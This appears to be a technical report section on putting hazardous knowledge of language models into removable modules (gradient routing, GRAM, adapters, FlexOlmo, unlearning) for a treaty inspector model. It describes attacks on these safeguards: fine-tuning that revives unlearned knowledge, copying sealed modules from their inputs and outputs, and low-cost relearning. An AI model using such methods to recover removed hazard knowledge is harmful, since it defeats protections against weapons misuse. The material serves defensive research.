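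Raw losses are hard to compare, because a drop from 3 to 2 takes far more training than a drop from 10 to 9. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. They first train a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size that sees all the data, and fit a curve L(s) to its loss on a subject after s steps. Running the curve backwards gives L⁻¹, the step at which the baseline reached a given loss. The compute ratio of a model M on a subject D is:

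CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(loss of M on D) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline on D)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline's loss on virology after s steps is 10 · s^(−0.1), and that it trains for 100,000 steps. Its final loss is about 3.16. Another model has a loss of 3.33, which the baseline reached at about step 59,000, so the other model's compute ratio is 0.59. A gap in loss of only 0.17 therefore corresponds to 41% of the baseline's training run.

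A compute ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the baseline, and the ratio can go above 1. Lower is better for a subject that should be gone. But even a model never trained on the subject won't score 0, because it has still learned grammar and common words, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on filtered data.

### Children's stories

The first GRAM experiment used two million short stories that a language model wrote on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four of the topics their own modules in a model with 26 million weights and left the other 44 to its core. With the module for alien encounters on, the model's compute ratio on those stories was 0.99, the same as for a filtered model trained on only the core topics and aliens. On stories about deadlines, whose module was off, the ratio was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the filtered model. The average over all the forgotten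 topics and combinations of modules was 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for filtering.

Samples of the model's writing illustrate the scores. One story begins with a character called Samuel hearing a whirring sound before dawn. He meets a small alien with big eyes when the alien module is on, and sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

When Roland and colleagues raised p_as from 0 to 1 in these small models, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on, from 0.90 to 0.97 on core topics, and from 0.69 to 0.89 on forgotten topics. Letting hazard text train the core therefore improves the whole model but worsens the separation. The 0.69 is lower than filtering achieved, probably because the core was slightly weaker, not because the model knew less about the topic than one that had never seen it.

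Intermediate values of p_cr worked best. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the core scored about 0.93 on its own topics with or without a module on. At 0, it scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never learned to avoid interfering with it. At 1, the core came to depend on the modules, and its score fell to 0.79 without one.

Adding more modules did little harm. When Roland and colleagues went from four special topics to 20, holding the total amount of special text fixed, the core's score stayed at around 0.88. Forgetting became slightly weaker as each module had less text to learn from.

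### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

In the test with real subjects, the 800-million-weight model used p_as = 0.5 and p_cr = 0.2. It saw the special subjects at three or four times their share of the data. The core's training data included general scientific papers in the same format as the virology and physics papers. Without them, a module might have gained much of its advantage from learning how papers are laid out.

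With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98, so the model was nearly as good as the baseline. The Wikipedia model, by contrast, remained poor at biology with its module on. GRAM's modules were larger, each a tenth as wide as the core's MLP, and hazard text could also improve the core half the time. The comparison is loose, because the subjects, amounts of data and ways of converting losses all differ.

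Roland and colleagues also looked at which words became harder to predict when a module was off. In a sentence about nuclear fission, the difficulty increased mainly for specialist terms such as "fission" and "scission", and hardly at all for grammatical words. This is more an illustration than a measurement, because they chose a few sentences to show the effect.

Modules can be combined. The virology score stayed the same when all four modules were on, although no more than one had been on at a time during training. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible models, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. Adapters, small add-on weights trained after the core, separated the subjects about as well but performed worse when combined.

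A module can also be partly on. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As they gradually raised that number, performance on the module's subject rose steadily and performance on general text stayed flat. For an inspector, the ability to combine modules is probably more useful. In the biology data centre, the inspector could run with only the virology module, so a thief there would find no module for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons.

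### From 50 million weights to five billion

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, up to five billion weights. Larger models got more data, and the special subjects always made up about 1% of it. At every size, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. Larger models had lower compute ratios on subjects whose modules were off. The researchers suggest that a small model's progress in virology is mostly progress in English, which a filtered model picks up from other text, while a large model goes on to learn facts that appear only in virology papers.

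This is encouraging, but the compute ratio always compares a model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out that bigger models are still better than smaller ones, in absolute terms, at the subjects they are supposed to have forgotten. A core that lags far behind a very capable baseline could still know enough to be dangerous. The team made only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and frontier models have far more than five billion weights. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not applied the method to its production models when the paper came out in July 2026.

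One jump in the results came from a change in how each update combined its training data. Training programs usually process a large batch in pieces, add up the gradients, and change the weights once. In most of the GRAM runs below five billion weights, all the pieces in one update followed the same rule about which weights could change. The five-billion run mixed hazard and general pieces in each update, and for each piece froze the weights it was not allowed to change. In a check at 200 million weights, this change alone raised the compute ratio with modules on from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio with modules off stayed at about 0.7. The check was a single run, but it suggests that builders could make a module much stronger without putting more of its subject into the core.

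### Absorption, or what happens to unlabelled hazards

Everything so far depends on labels, and no one can label every dangerous passage in a training set. If the builders filter the data, the core still trains on each dangerous document they miss. Gradient routing reduces this problem through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

In their explanation, labelled hazard text first creates useful features in the module, such as a unit that responds to text about viruses. When the model later trains on an unlabelled virology document, that unit responds too and improves the prediction. This leaves a smaller error, which weakens the training signal that would teach the core the same thing.

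For this to work, the module must be on while the model trains on unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, gives each subject its own MLP and runs only one at a time. When Cloud and colleagues tested it on the stories about trees, deleting the special MLP removed the subject only if every such story had a label. The ordinary MLP processed any unlabelled stories without the special MLP, so it learned about trees from them.

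Roland and colleagues measured absorption with 400-million-weight models on the same four subjects, after hiding half of the labels. For filtering, they treated the unlabelled text as general text. For GRAM, they switched on the core and all the modules and trained them all on it. With the modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the special subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the filtered model. Lower is better here, so GRAM had kept much more of the unlabelled material out of the core. But it did slightly worse on general text, scoring 0.96 against 0.99.

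More direct evidence comes from a small model that Shilov and colleagues trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. After training, they fed it text in both languages without any masks and measured the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the module than in the core, and English text did the reverse, as absorption predicts. But the core's gradients were almost as large for Spanish as for English, so gradient size can't be the whole explanation. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the gradients' direction matters too.

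Both tests favoured the method. Spanish is easy to tell from English, whereas a dangerous virology paper can look a lot like a harmless one. Roland and colleagues also hid labels at random, so the labelled half was representative of the unlabelled half, but real labelling errors cluster. A classifier that doesn't recognise a laboratory technique will miss every document about it, and the module may then have no feature that responds to that technique. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

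In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one position in the list of numbers that passes between layers. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that position included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. So absorption can reach beyond the labelled examples to related ones. This gives some reason for hope that an inspector's module trained on known weapons research would also collect related dangers that nobody had labelled, but it might also collect harmless virology that the core needs.

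The half-labelled experiment also doesn't show how well the models perform with a module switched on, which is the result an inspector's builders would most want. Roland and colleagues scored those models only with every module off. They had also shrunk each module from a tenth of the width of an ordinary MLP to about an eightieth, because the method needed different sizes to work well in this setting. It is unknown whether modules this small would be any good when switched on.

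### Later training and existing models

A model that has only learned to predict text needs further training before it can work as an inspector, because it must also follow instructions and give its verdict in the agreed form. Roland and colleagues don't yet know how to do that training with a GRAM model, or whether it would blur the separation. It might, because the builders would teach the inspector to judge dangerous documents by showing it examples, and every weight updated in that training could take in some of the dangerous content.

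The inspector's builders could carry the masks over into this stage. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model has two adapters, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector flags an answer as unwanted behaviour, the first adapter gets no update and the second gets one of double strength, so that the total pressure on the model stays roughly the same. The builders might similarly send lessons about hazards to the module and lessons about the form of a verdict to the core. This would be harder than it sounds, because a good verdict on a virology paper draws on both kinds of lesson.

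Builders may also prefer to start from a finished model, because training a large one from scratch is very expensive. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to do this for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers each have many MLP blocks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and runs only the few with the highest scores. The method sets some experts aside for hazards. Training updates only the routers and the experts. The routers learn from all the text, the hazard experts only from hazard text, and the original experts only from general text. On general text, the program also sets the hazard experts' scores to minus infinity so that the router can't choose them. The hazard knowledge already in the original experts is then supposed to decay, because nothing in the general text reinforces it.

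Decay of that kind is a weaker guarantee than never having learned the material. The attention blocks, the embeddings and the experts that every token passes through also stay frozen, so they keep any hazard knowledge they had at the start. For an inspector whose core a host may obtain, training from scratch with masks looks safer.

### Keeping the module instead of deleting it

These methods were built to delete a module or withhold it from some users. If a company deletes the virology module before releasing a model, the public never receives the weights that hold the virology knowledge. If it keeps the module for approved laboratories, it still runs the whole model on machines it controls. But an inspector's module has to work on a machine in the host's building, on the host's data, while the host looks for ways to access what the module knows. None of the experiments tested those conditions.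 Roland and colleagues measured how well their model predicted text with its modules on, but nobody tried to extract a module's knowledge by questioning the model or watching it run.

This changes which settings are sensible. A company that sells access to a model cares a great deal about general performance and might accept p_as = 0.5 to get it. An inspector only has to be good at inspecting, and the host may obtain its core, so its builders could set p_as to 0 and accept a somewhat weaker model. In the story experiment, that setting lowered the compute ratio by about a tenth on core topics and about an eighth on topics with their module on. If the core will run only inside the same protected hardware as the module, the builders can use a higher value.

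Keeping the module has one possible advantage. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring a module's activity to see when a model is using the ability stored in it. An inspector's operators might use this to check that the module is active only during an agreed inspection. They might also treat strong activity on a document as a reason to look closer, although a module trained on all of virology would respond to harmless papers too.

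The layer formula also shows why the core has to run behind the same seal as the module whenever the module is on, even if the core on its own holds nothing dangerous. GRAM puts a piece of each module, a small MLP, in every layer, and the 800-million-weight model has 24 layers. If the builders locked only the module's weights in protected hardware and let the host's ordinary machines run the core, the host would send h_in into the protected part and get the module's output back 24 times for each token. With enough of these input-output pairs, the host could train its own MLPs to imitate the module's. It would then have a working copy of the module without ever reading its weights.

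## Other ways to separate the knowledge

GRAM uses ordinary text and hazard text in the same large training run. This is expensive, and whoever trains the core must also handle the hazard documents. Other methods avoid one or both problems, but they usually separate the knowledge less well.

### Adapters on a clean core

Builders can train the core on filtered data, freeze it, and then add the hazard knowledge as a small correction to its weights. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If W is one of the core's grids of weights, the corrected layer uses

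W + BA

where A and B are two thin grids, and training changes only those two. If W is 6,400 by 1,600, then A has r rows of 1,600 numbers and B has r columns of 6,400. The number r is called the rank. A full correction to W would have 10.24 million numbers, but at rank 64 the adapter has only 512,000.

Roland and colleagues compared this approach with GRAM. They trained a core on general text, froze it, and trained one adapter per subject on equal parts subject text and general text. In total, this took no more computing power than one ordinary training run. On virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, the adapters kept and removed knowledge about as well as GRAM's modules, and the results remained similar in models of up to five billion weights. On the children's stories, the adapters separated the topics slightly better, with a compute ratio of 0.69 on forgotten topics against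 GRAM's 0.77. But their core was weaker, at 0.84 against 0.94, probably because the adapters used part of a fixed training budget.

The shape of the removable part seems to matter little. In a model with 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues trained adapters by GRAM's rules and small MLPs by the adapter recipe. The results depended on the training recipe and hardly at all on the shape.

The two methods differ more when several subjects are on at once. With all four adapters on, the model did worse on every kind of text than with the virology adapter alone, while GRAM's virology score held steady. Roland and colleagues say they can't clearly explain the difference. One possibility is that GRAM's core keeps learning while modules are on and adjusts to them, which a frozen core can't do. If so, GRAM's modules should also combine badly when p_as and p_cr are both 0, since the core would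 then never train with a module on.

An inspector could work around this by reading each document once per adapter. That would multiply the compute needed, and the inspector might miss a document that only someone who understands two of the fields would recognize as dangerous.

Incomplete labels are a bigger problem. In Roland and colleagues' test with half the labels hidden, the adapter method was no better than filtering at keeping the special subjects out of the core, and much worse than GRAM. The core had learned from the unlabelled hazard text before any adapter existed to absorb it. The main tests may also overstate how well adapters work, because each adapter had little text to learn from. Roland and colleagues warn that adapters may not keep up when there is much more to learn.

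Adapters let builders start from an existing model, but it must be one trained without the dangerous material, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Most large models were trained on much of the public web, including virology. Removing an adapter from such a model would take away only what the adapter added and leave the virology from the original training.

Adapters are also easier to copy than MLPs if the core runs outside the seal. An adapter's contribution to a layer is BAx, a linear function of the input x. A host that sees the adapter's inputs and outputs can therefore solve for BA with linear algebra, up to rounding error, instead of training an imitation. If x has 1,600 entries, the host needs 1,600 linearly independent inputs and their outputs, which a document of a few thousand tokens could supply. Merging the adapter into the core doesn't help if the merged weights can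 leak, because anyone with the original core can subtract its weights and recover the adapter.

### Experts trained in different places

DEMix has one expert per subject, all the same size, and no large shared MLP. Roland and colleagues argue that each expert therefore has to relearn basic language from its own subject's text, which it can't realistically do when the subject is 1% of the data. On the children's stories, DEMix had a compute ratio of 0.25 on core topics and 0.18 on topics it was meant to keep. Its ratio on forgotten topics was also low, at 0.26, but only because it performed poorly on all topics.

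Later designs keep a general expert active alongside the specialists. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* so that organisations could contribute to a shared model without handing over their documents. The researchers first trained a public model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then copies the public model's MLPs and trains the copy on private data. During this training, the original MLPs run alongside the copy, but they and the attention blocks stay frozen. Because every owner's expert learns to work with the same public model, the experts can later work together without joint training.

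For each token, the router's score for expert i is

r_i · x + b_i

where x is the list of numbers for the token and r_i is a list that owner i learns from its own data. The number b_i is negative, so that the router prefers the public expert in doubtful cases. To remove an expert, the operator deletes its MLPs and its r_i. Nothing else in the model has learned from that owner's data, so the removal is complete.

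Shi and colleagues tried this with seven stand-ins for private collections, including news, code and academic papers. The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, and the public model averaged 42.4. On mathematics, the combined model scored 48.5 and the public model 8.2. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks.

This arrangement would suit an agency whose hazard documents can't leave its building, because the agency could train the expert itself and send only the weights. Shi and colleagues checked whether someone with the weights could recover the documents. They gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and looked for continuations that nearly matched the originals. The public model, which had not trained on the collection, reproduced 0.1% of them, the mathematics expert 1.6%, and the combined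 model 0.7%. These rates are low, but they measure only near-verbatim copying, and a thief who wants to know how to grow a virus doesn't need the original wording.

The router's list r_i starts as an average over the owner's documents, so it indicates what they are about and needs the same protection as the expert. The router can also fail to pick the hazard expert for a document whose subject is disguised, and the negative b_i makes this more likely. GRAM avoids that failure because its operator switches the module on for the whole inspection. An inspector built on FlexOlmo could avoid it too by forcing the hazard expert on for every token.

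Each FlexOlmo expert has about four billion weights, which is a lot to fit into protected hardware. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) shrank the experts after training. They subtracted the public model's weights from each expert's and kept only the r strongest components of the difference, which turned the expert into an adapter. This cut the whole model from 33.27 billion weights to 10.75 billion, and its average score rose slightly, from 45.46 to 47.18. The improvement in score may not be real, because they chose the values of r using the same tests that produced the scores.

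The best rank ranged from 16 for creative writing to 2,048 for mathematics and academic papers. Tests of reasoning needed higher ranks than tests of knowledge. An inspector has to work out what a document would let someone do, so its module may need to be larger than one that only stores facts.

Experts of this kind still have to learn to follow instructions and give verdicts. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) extends the approach to these later stages of training and reports that freezing everything outside the expert no longer worked. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 with the embeddings and output layer frozen and 46.4 with them unfrozen. Reinforcement learning required unfreezing the attention blocks too. Each expert therefore ended up with its own version of the shared layers, and the researchers averaged these versions when they combined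 the experts.

The combined model performed nearly as well as a model retrained on everything, scoring 49.1 overall against 50.5. Replacing the coding expert with a better one raised the coding score by 16.5 points without hurting other subjects. But averaging would be a problem for an inspector. If the hazard expert's training changed the shared layers, part of that change would stay in the core after the expert was removed. Morrison and colleagues did not test removal, so nobody knows how much knowledge would remain.

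Their recipe suggests a way around this. The shared layers stay frozen during the first stage, which teaches the subject matter, so builders could confine the hazard documents to that stage and then use harmless examples to teach the form of a verdict. The final step, training the router, normally uses examples from every subject, so builders would have to find harmless substitutes there too.

### A set of units for every source

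Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, separate knowledge by where it came from so that a developer can withdraw a single article after training, for instance if its publisher objects.

Each MLP block in their model has 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. A random-number generator seeded with an article's title picks 100 sinks for that article, and only those sinks and the shared units are active when the model trains on it. No mask stops the shared units from learning the article's facts, but updates from every other article interfere with that learning. The article's sinks are mostly idle the rest of the time, so they are the first to learn a fact that appears only in that article. As in absorption, this leaves the shared units little to learn from it.

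Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. They tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions, comparing the probabilities it assigned to the right answer and to plausible wrong ones. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model lost most facts that appeared only in the first article and kept facts that other articles repeated. A model retrained without the article behaved much the same way.

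The method is precise but poorly suited to removing hazardous knowledge. Suppose forty papers describe a laboratory technique that an agreement forbids. The training is designed to put facts shared across papers in the units that stay on, so switching off the sinks of all forty papers would remove the details peculiar to each but could leave the technique itself. The method would work better for a hazard that appeared in one paper and nowhere else.

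Builders could instead treat all the dangerous material as one source. In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues sorted web pages into 5,000 clusters by topic and put the seven Harry Potter books in a separate cluster. With that cluster's sinks on, the model continued the opening of the first book with text about Hogwarts and Dudley. When the sinks were off, it wrote about a meeting of an association of colleges instead, and it predicted the text of the books no better than a model that was not trained on them.

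Dangerous biology is much harder to separate from other knowledge than the Harry Potter books, which are full of names and events that rarely appear elsewhere. Treating the hazard as one source also makes accurate labels necessary again, because a paper in the wrong cluster would train the wrong sinks.

Sealing would also be awkward because about 75,000 articles share each sink in the Wikipedia model. Locking away one article's sinks would take something from many others. Anyone with the weights, the generator and an article's title can also work out which sinks it uses. The whole model would therefore have to stay sealed.

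### Unlearning in a finished model

Unlearning methods start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge and train it further to suppress that knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced one of the best known, now called RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It changes the model's intermediate states on hazardous text and tries to leave them alone on other text. The loss has two parts:

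L = ‖M(x_f) − (M₀(x_f) + c·h)‖² + α‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²

M₀ gives the original model's states at one chosen layer, and M gives those of the model in training. The first part of the loss is small when the states on hazardous text x_f have moved by c in the direction h. The second part, weighted by α, is small when the states on harmless text x_r have not changed. Training changes only three layers.

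The first version of the method derived h by comparing the model's states on two prompts, one telling it that it was a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism and the other that it was an expert. This was meant to make the model process dangerous text as a novice would. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU's changes as too indiscriminate where dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap.

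Li and colleagues applied their version to a model with seven billion weights. Its score on WMDP-Bio fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while its score on a broad academic exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model lost much of the introductory knowledge of virology and computer security tested in that exam. An inspector's core would need that knowledge to read ordinary papers.

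Entropy maximisation acts on the model's predictions instead. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, and is highest when every token is equally likely. The method trains the model towards this even spread on hazardous text, and as usual on everything else. Roland and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a perfectly even spread would give a loss of about 10.8 on every token. Each combination of subjects also needed its own unlearning run and copy of the model.

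Both methods hide an ability without putting it anywhere else. Fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of entropy maximisation in Roland and colleagues' tests, so much of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that steers the model's intermediate states while it runs. This lowers the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47% but changes no weights, so anyone who copies the weights without the steering has the original model. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) also reports near-chance scores on WMDP, with less damage to general ability than more aggressive methods cause. Such low scores are useful in a chatbot, but they don't make the weights safe to leave with a host.

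A builder might try to make a removable module out of RMU by subtracting the unlearned model's weights from the original's. The difference would fit in three layers, and adding it back would restore the ability exactly. But it would work more like a key than a module, because most of the knowledge would still be in the core, scrambled. A thief might unscramble it by fine-tuning the core, without the key.

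### Moving knowledge after training

A better method for an inspector would take a finished model and move the knowledge into new weights. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) did something like this in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* for image classifiers that had learned from corrupted data. They added new units to the model and trained the original units to get the known bad examples wrong. Then they trained the enlarged model on all the data, sending every known bad example through the same set of new units while continuing to push those examples out of the original ones. Finally, they discarded the new units.

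In one test, a small pattern made the classifier put any corrupted image in the same category, and Schoepf and colleagues had identified half of the corrupted images. The original units gave the corrupted answer for 99% of them at the start and about 10% afterwards. The model still gave that answer with its new units on, so the corrupted behaviour had moved to those units.

REM can also work when only some of the bad data is labeled, which is what an inspector's builders want when they can't find every dangerous document. It restored the right answer for 81% of corrupted images, compared with 54% for retraining without the known corrupted images. Both figures are averages over several kinds of corruption and different shares of the corrupted images being known.

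Separating knowledge in a small image classifier is still far from doing so in a language model. A pattern that triggers one wrong answer is a simple association, whereas virology consists of thousands of facts connected to the rest of biology. REM's removal step also uses an unlearning method called negative preference optimisation. When Ghosal and colleagues tried that method on the Harry Potter books, fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within ten steps. The original units might therefore keep a hidden copy of the knowledge that seemed to have moved.

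### Choosing a method

If a host may obtain the inspector's core, the safest methods are those in which the core never learns from the hazard text. Adapters on a filtered core are the simplest choice if the builders can label that text reliably and need only one subject at a time. GRAM is better if the labels are patchy or the builders need to combine several subjects. FlexOlmo fits best when the documents can't leave their owner. Unlearning could be an extra precaution on a core that stays sealed, but it can't supply the module.

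| Method | Training needed | Can it use an existing model? | Do several hazards combine? | Can the part be physically removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | One full run | No | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA adapters | One full run for the core, then a short one per hazard | Yes, if it never saw the hazard | Poorly when added together | Yes |
| DEMix | One full run | No | No, one expert runs at a time | Yes, but hazard text also trains the shared layers |
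| FlexOlmo | One full run for the public model, then one per expert | Yes, if it never saw the hazard | Yes for ordinary subjects | Yes, with its part of the router |
| Morrison and colleagues' experts | Several stages per expert, then router training | Yes, if it never saw the hazard | Yes for ordinary subjects | Only partly if training changed the shared layers |
| Natively Unlearnable LLMs | One full run | No | Untested | Only by zeroing units that other sources use |
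| RMU | A short extra run | Yes | It can suppress several | No, there is no separate part |
| Entropy maximisation | A short extra run per combination | Yes | It can suppress several, with a new copy for each combination | No, there is no separate part |
| REM | An extra run | Yes, but tested only on image classifiers | Untested | Yes, but the original units may keep a copy |

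## Testing both halves of the inspector

An inspector with a hazard module has to pass two tests before anyone relies on it. First, the core alone must lack the hazard knowledge, or a host that copies the core gets that knowledge too. Second, the core and module together must tell violations from permitted work, or there is no reason to build the module. Researchers have run many versions of the first test, but nobody appears to have run the second on a model with a removable module.

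### How much spilled into the core

Spillover is hazard knowledge that ends up in the core during training, mostly from hazardous text that nobody labelled. Shilov and colleagues measured it by working out how much hazardous text an ordinary model would need to be trained on to match the core's performance on the subject.

They first trained a series of ordinary models on all the harmless text plus increasing amounts of hazard text. This gave them a curve of loss on hazard text against the number of hazard tokens read. They then deleted the module from a model trained with Selective Gradient Masking, measured its loss, and found the point on the curve with the same loss. If that point is at n_eq tokens, and the model trained on n_un unlabelled hazard tokens, then:

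spillover = n_eq / n_un

Their example used the English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the hazard and a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, left unlabelled. With its Spanish module deleted, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the spillover was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. For data filtering, the spillover is 1 by definition, since the model learns in the ordinary way from every hazard token the filter misses.

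In the largest model tested, with 64 million weights, spillover stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Spillover was higher in smaller models. The trend is good, but an inspector would be far larger than any of these models.

A small ratio can also hide a lot of knowledge. If a virology paper runs to 10,000 tokens, 965,000 tokens is nearly a hundred papers. Builders should therefore report n_eq as well as the ratio. Even then, the loss is an average over many words, so a core can have a high loss and still retain one dangerous fact.

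Another problem is that a model may give hazard words extremely low probabilities just after losing its module, which raises the loss even if the knowledge is still there. In most of their tests, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by training a small adjustment to how readily the model produces each token. For simplicity, they left this correction out of the spillover measurement, so 0.007 may be somewhat too low.

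### How fast the knowledge comes back

A relearning test fine-tunes the stripped core on hazard data to see how quickly the ability returns. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

Shilov and colleagues ran this test on their Wikipedia models, training them further on equal parts biology and other text. They counted the steps each model needed to match an ordinary model's loss on biology. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The model trained with Selective Gradient Masking needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, and so did the model trained without biology or its neighbouring subjects. A model trained without the biology articles but with the neighbouring subjects needed 325 steps.

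The gap between unlearning and filtering depends on how thorough the filter is. Rathi and Radford ran a similar test on their largest medical models. The word-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model. The document-filtered model, which had kept more medical knowledge, needed only 1.5 times as many.

Roland and colleagues used a much smaller attack on GRAM. In the children's story experiment, they fine-tuned each stripped model for 75 steps on about 33,000 tokens per forgotten topic. The compute ratios on those topics, where 1 means as good as an ordinary model, changed as follows:

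| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, modules off | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters removed | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.84 | 0.98 |

After entropy maximisation, the model recovered nearly all of its ability, while GRAM recovered about as much as a model never trained on the topics. The results were similar for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, where the attack used about half a million tokens per subject.

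The GRAM result also depends on p_as, the probability that hazard text may change the core. In the stories, the ratio after fine-tuning was 0.78 when p_as was 0 and 0.97 when it was 1. This is another reason to set p_as to 0 for a core that a host may obtain.

Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned their Harry Potter model on some of the text of the books and measured its loss on the rest. With the books' sinks turned off, the loss fell at nearly the same rate as in a model that had never been trained on the books. They also searched automatically for short prompts that would make the model reproduce passages from the books, and the search worked no better than it did on the model that had never been trained on them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, whose method moves hazards into removable experts in a finished model, reports that its removal survived later fine-tuning, while removal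 by nine unlearning methods did not. That is encouraging for builders who can't train from scratch, but unlearning methods are easy to beat on this test.

### Telling hidden knowledge from new learning

Fine-tuning on hazard text both teaches a model new facts and revives ones it already knew, so a relearning test mixes the two effects. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to separate them. They collected facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of twentieth-century events. After applying an unlearning method to all of these facts, they retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Apart from lucky guesses, any of the remaining facts it got right must already have been in the weights.

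They scored the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two other methods on knowledge from pretraining, mainly in a model with eight billion weights. The recovery rate was at least 88% when the unlearning did little damage to other subjects. An inspector's builders could run the same test on their core with independent facts from the hazard data. They should use facts that were in the pretraining data. Deeb and Roger also tried invented birthdays that they had added by fine-tuning, and their results suggest that tests on such late additions make unlearning look more robust than it is.

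The test questions also need care. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the ignorance last longer, but the models' scores on biothreat questions often rose. False text can't have taught the models the right answers, and the researchers suspect that it made them better at exploiting patterns in the questions. To reduce such effects, the researchers discarded every multiple-choice question that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

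### What a small attack leaves untested

Roland and colleagues say their half-million-token attack models a "limited adversary", and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model. The attack also became smaller relative to the training data as their models grew. Half a million tokens is about 22% of the virology text used to train their smallest model and 0.2% of that used to train their largest. They found that larger models recovered less of the knowledge after fine-tuning, but this is partly because those models faced a relatively weaker attack.

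O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 600 times as many tokens, but even an attack on that scale costs only about $50 per run, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

They also ran their own attacks on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of up to three billion weights without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on those proteins. Models of every size recovered their overall performance on viral proteins, and the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. These figures exclude the work of finding the data, which was public.

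It is unclear whether bigger models would be harder to retrain. Larger protein models needed a greater share of their original training data to recover, but Rathi and Radford's larger medical models needed a smaller share.

At least at these sizes, a model that never saw the hazard can learn it with little training, however the core is built. Builders should therefore require the core to relearn the hazard no faster than a filtered model of the same size and general ability. A host that steals a core meeting this requirement gains no head start on the hazard. The host still has to find the hazard data, which is easier in biology than in nuclear weapons design.

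### Entangled knowledge and rediscovery

Some hazard knowledge can be inferred from ordinary knowledge. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate a dangerous ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. Ghosal and colleagues found a mild form of this in Wikipedia. A model retrained without a particular article still got some facts right that appeared only in that article, presumably by inferring them from related articles. Turning off the article's sinks did not remove those facts either.

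The separation hasn't failed if a core can supply such a fact. The filtered model is again the right comparison, because no module could have locked away a fact that both models can supply. A list of those facts would help negotiators see which parts of a hazard no module can contain.

The protein models inferred much less. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, and training on the other viruses didn't make up the loss. But an average over families was misleading. In the largest model, retroviruses were the only family for which filtering clearly harmed predictions of how mutations affect a protein. Filtering made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. A core can therefore pass on virology as a whole but fail on a particular dangerous virus, so examiners should test each hazard separately.

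A more capable core might rediscover what its training data left out. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned basic French from scraps quoted in English documents. They warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a few in its prompt. They argue that filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason at length about the subject, giving monitoring software more to detect. In a blog post on GRAM, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues make a similar argument about a model that learns virology from its prompt, and add that this takes more computing power than already knowing the subject.

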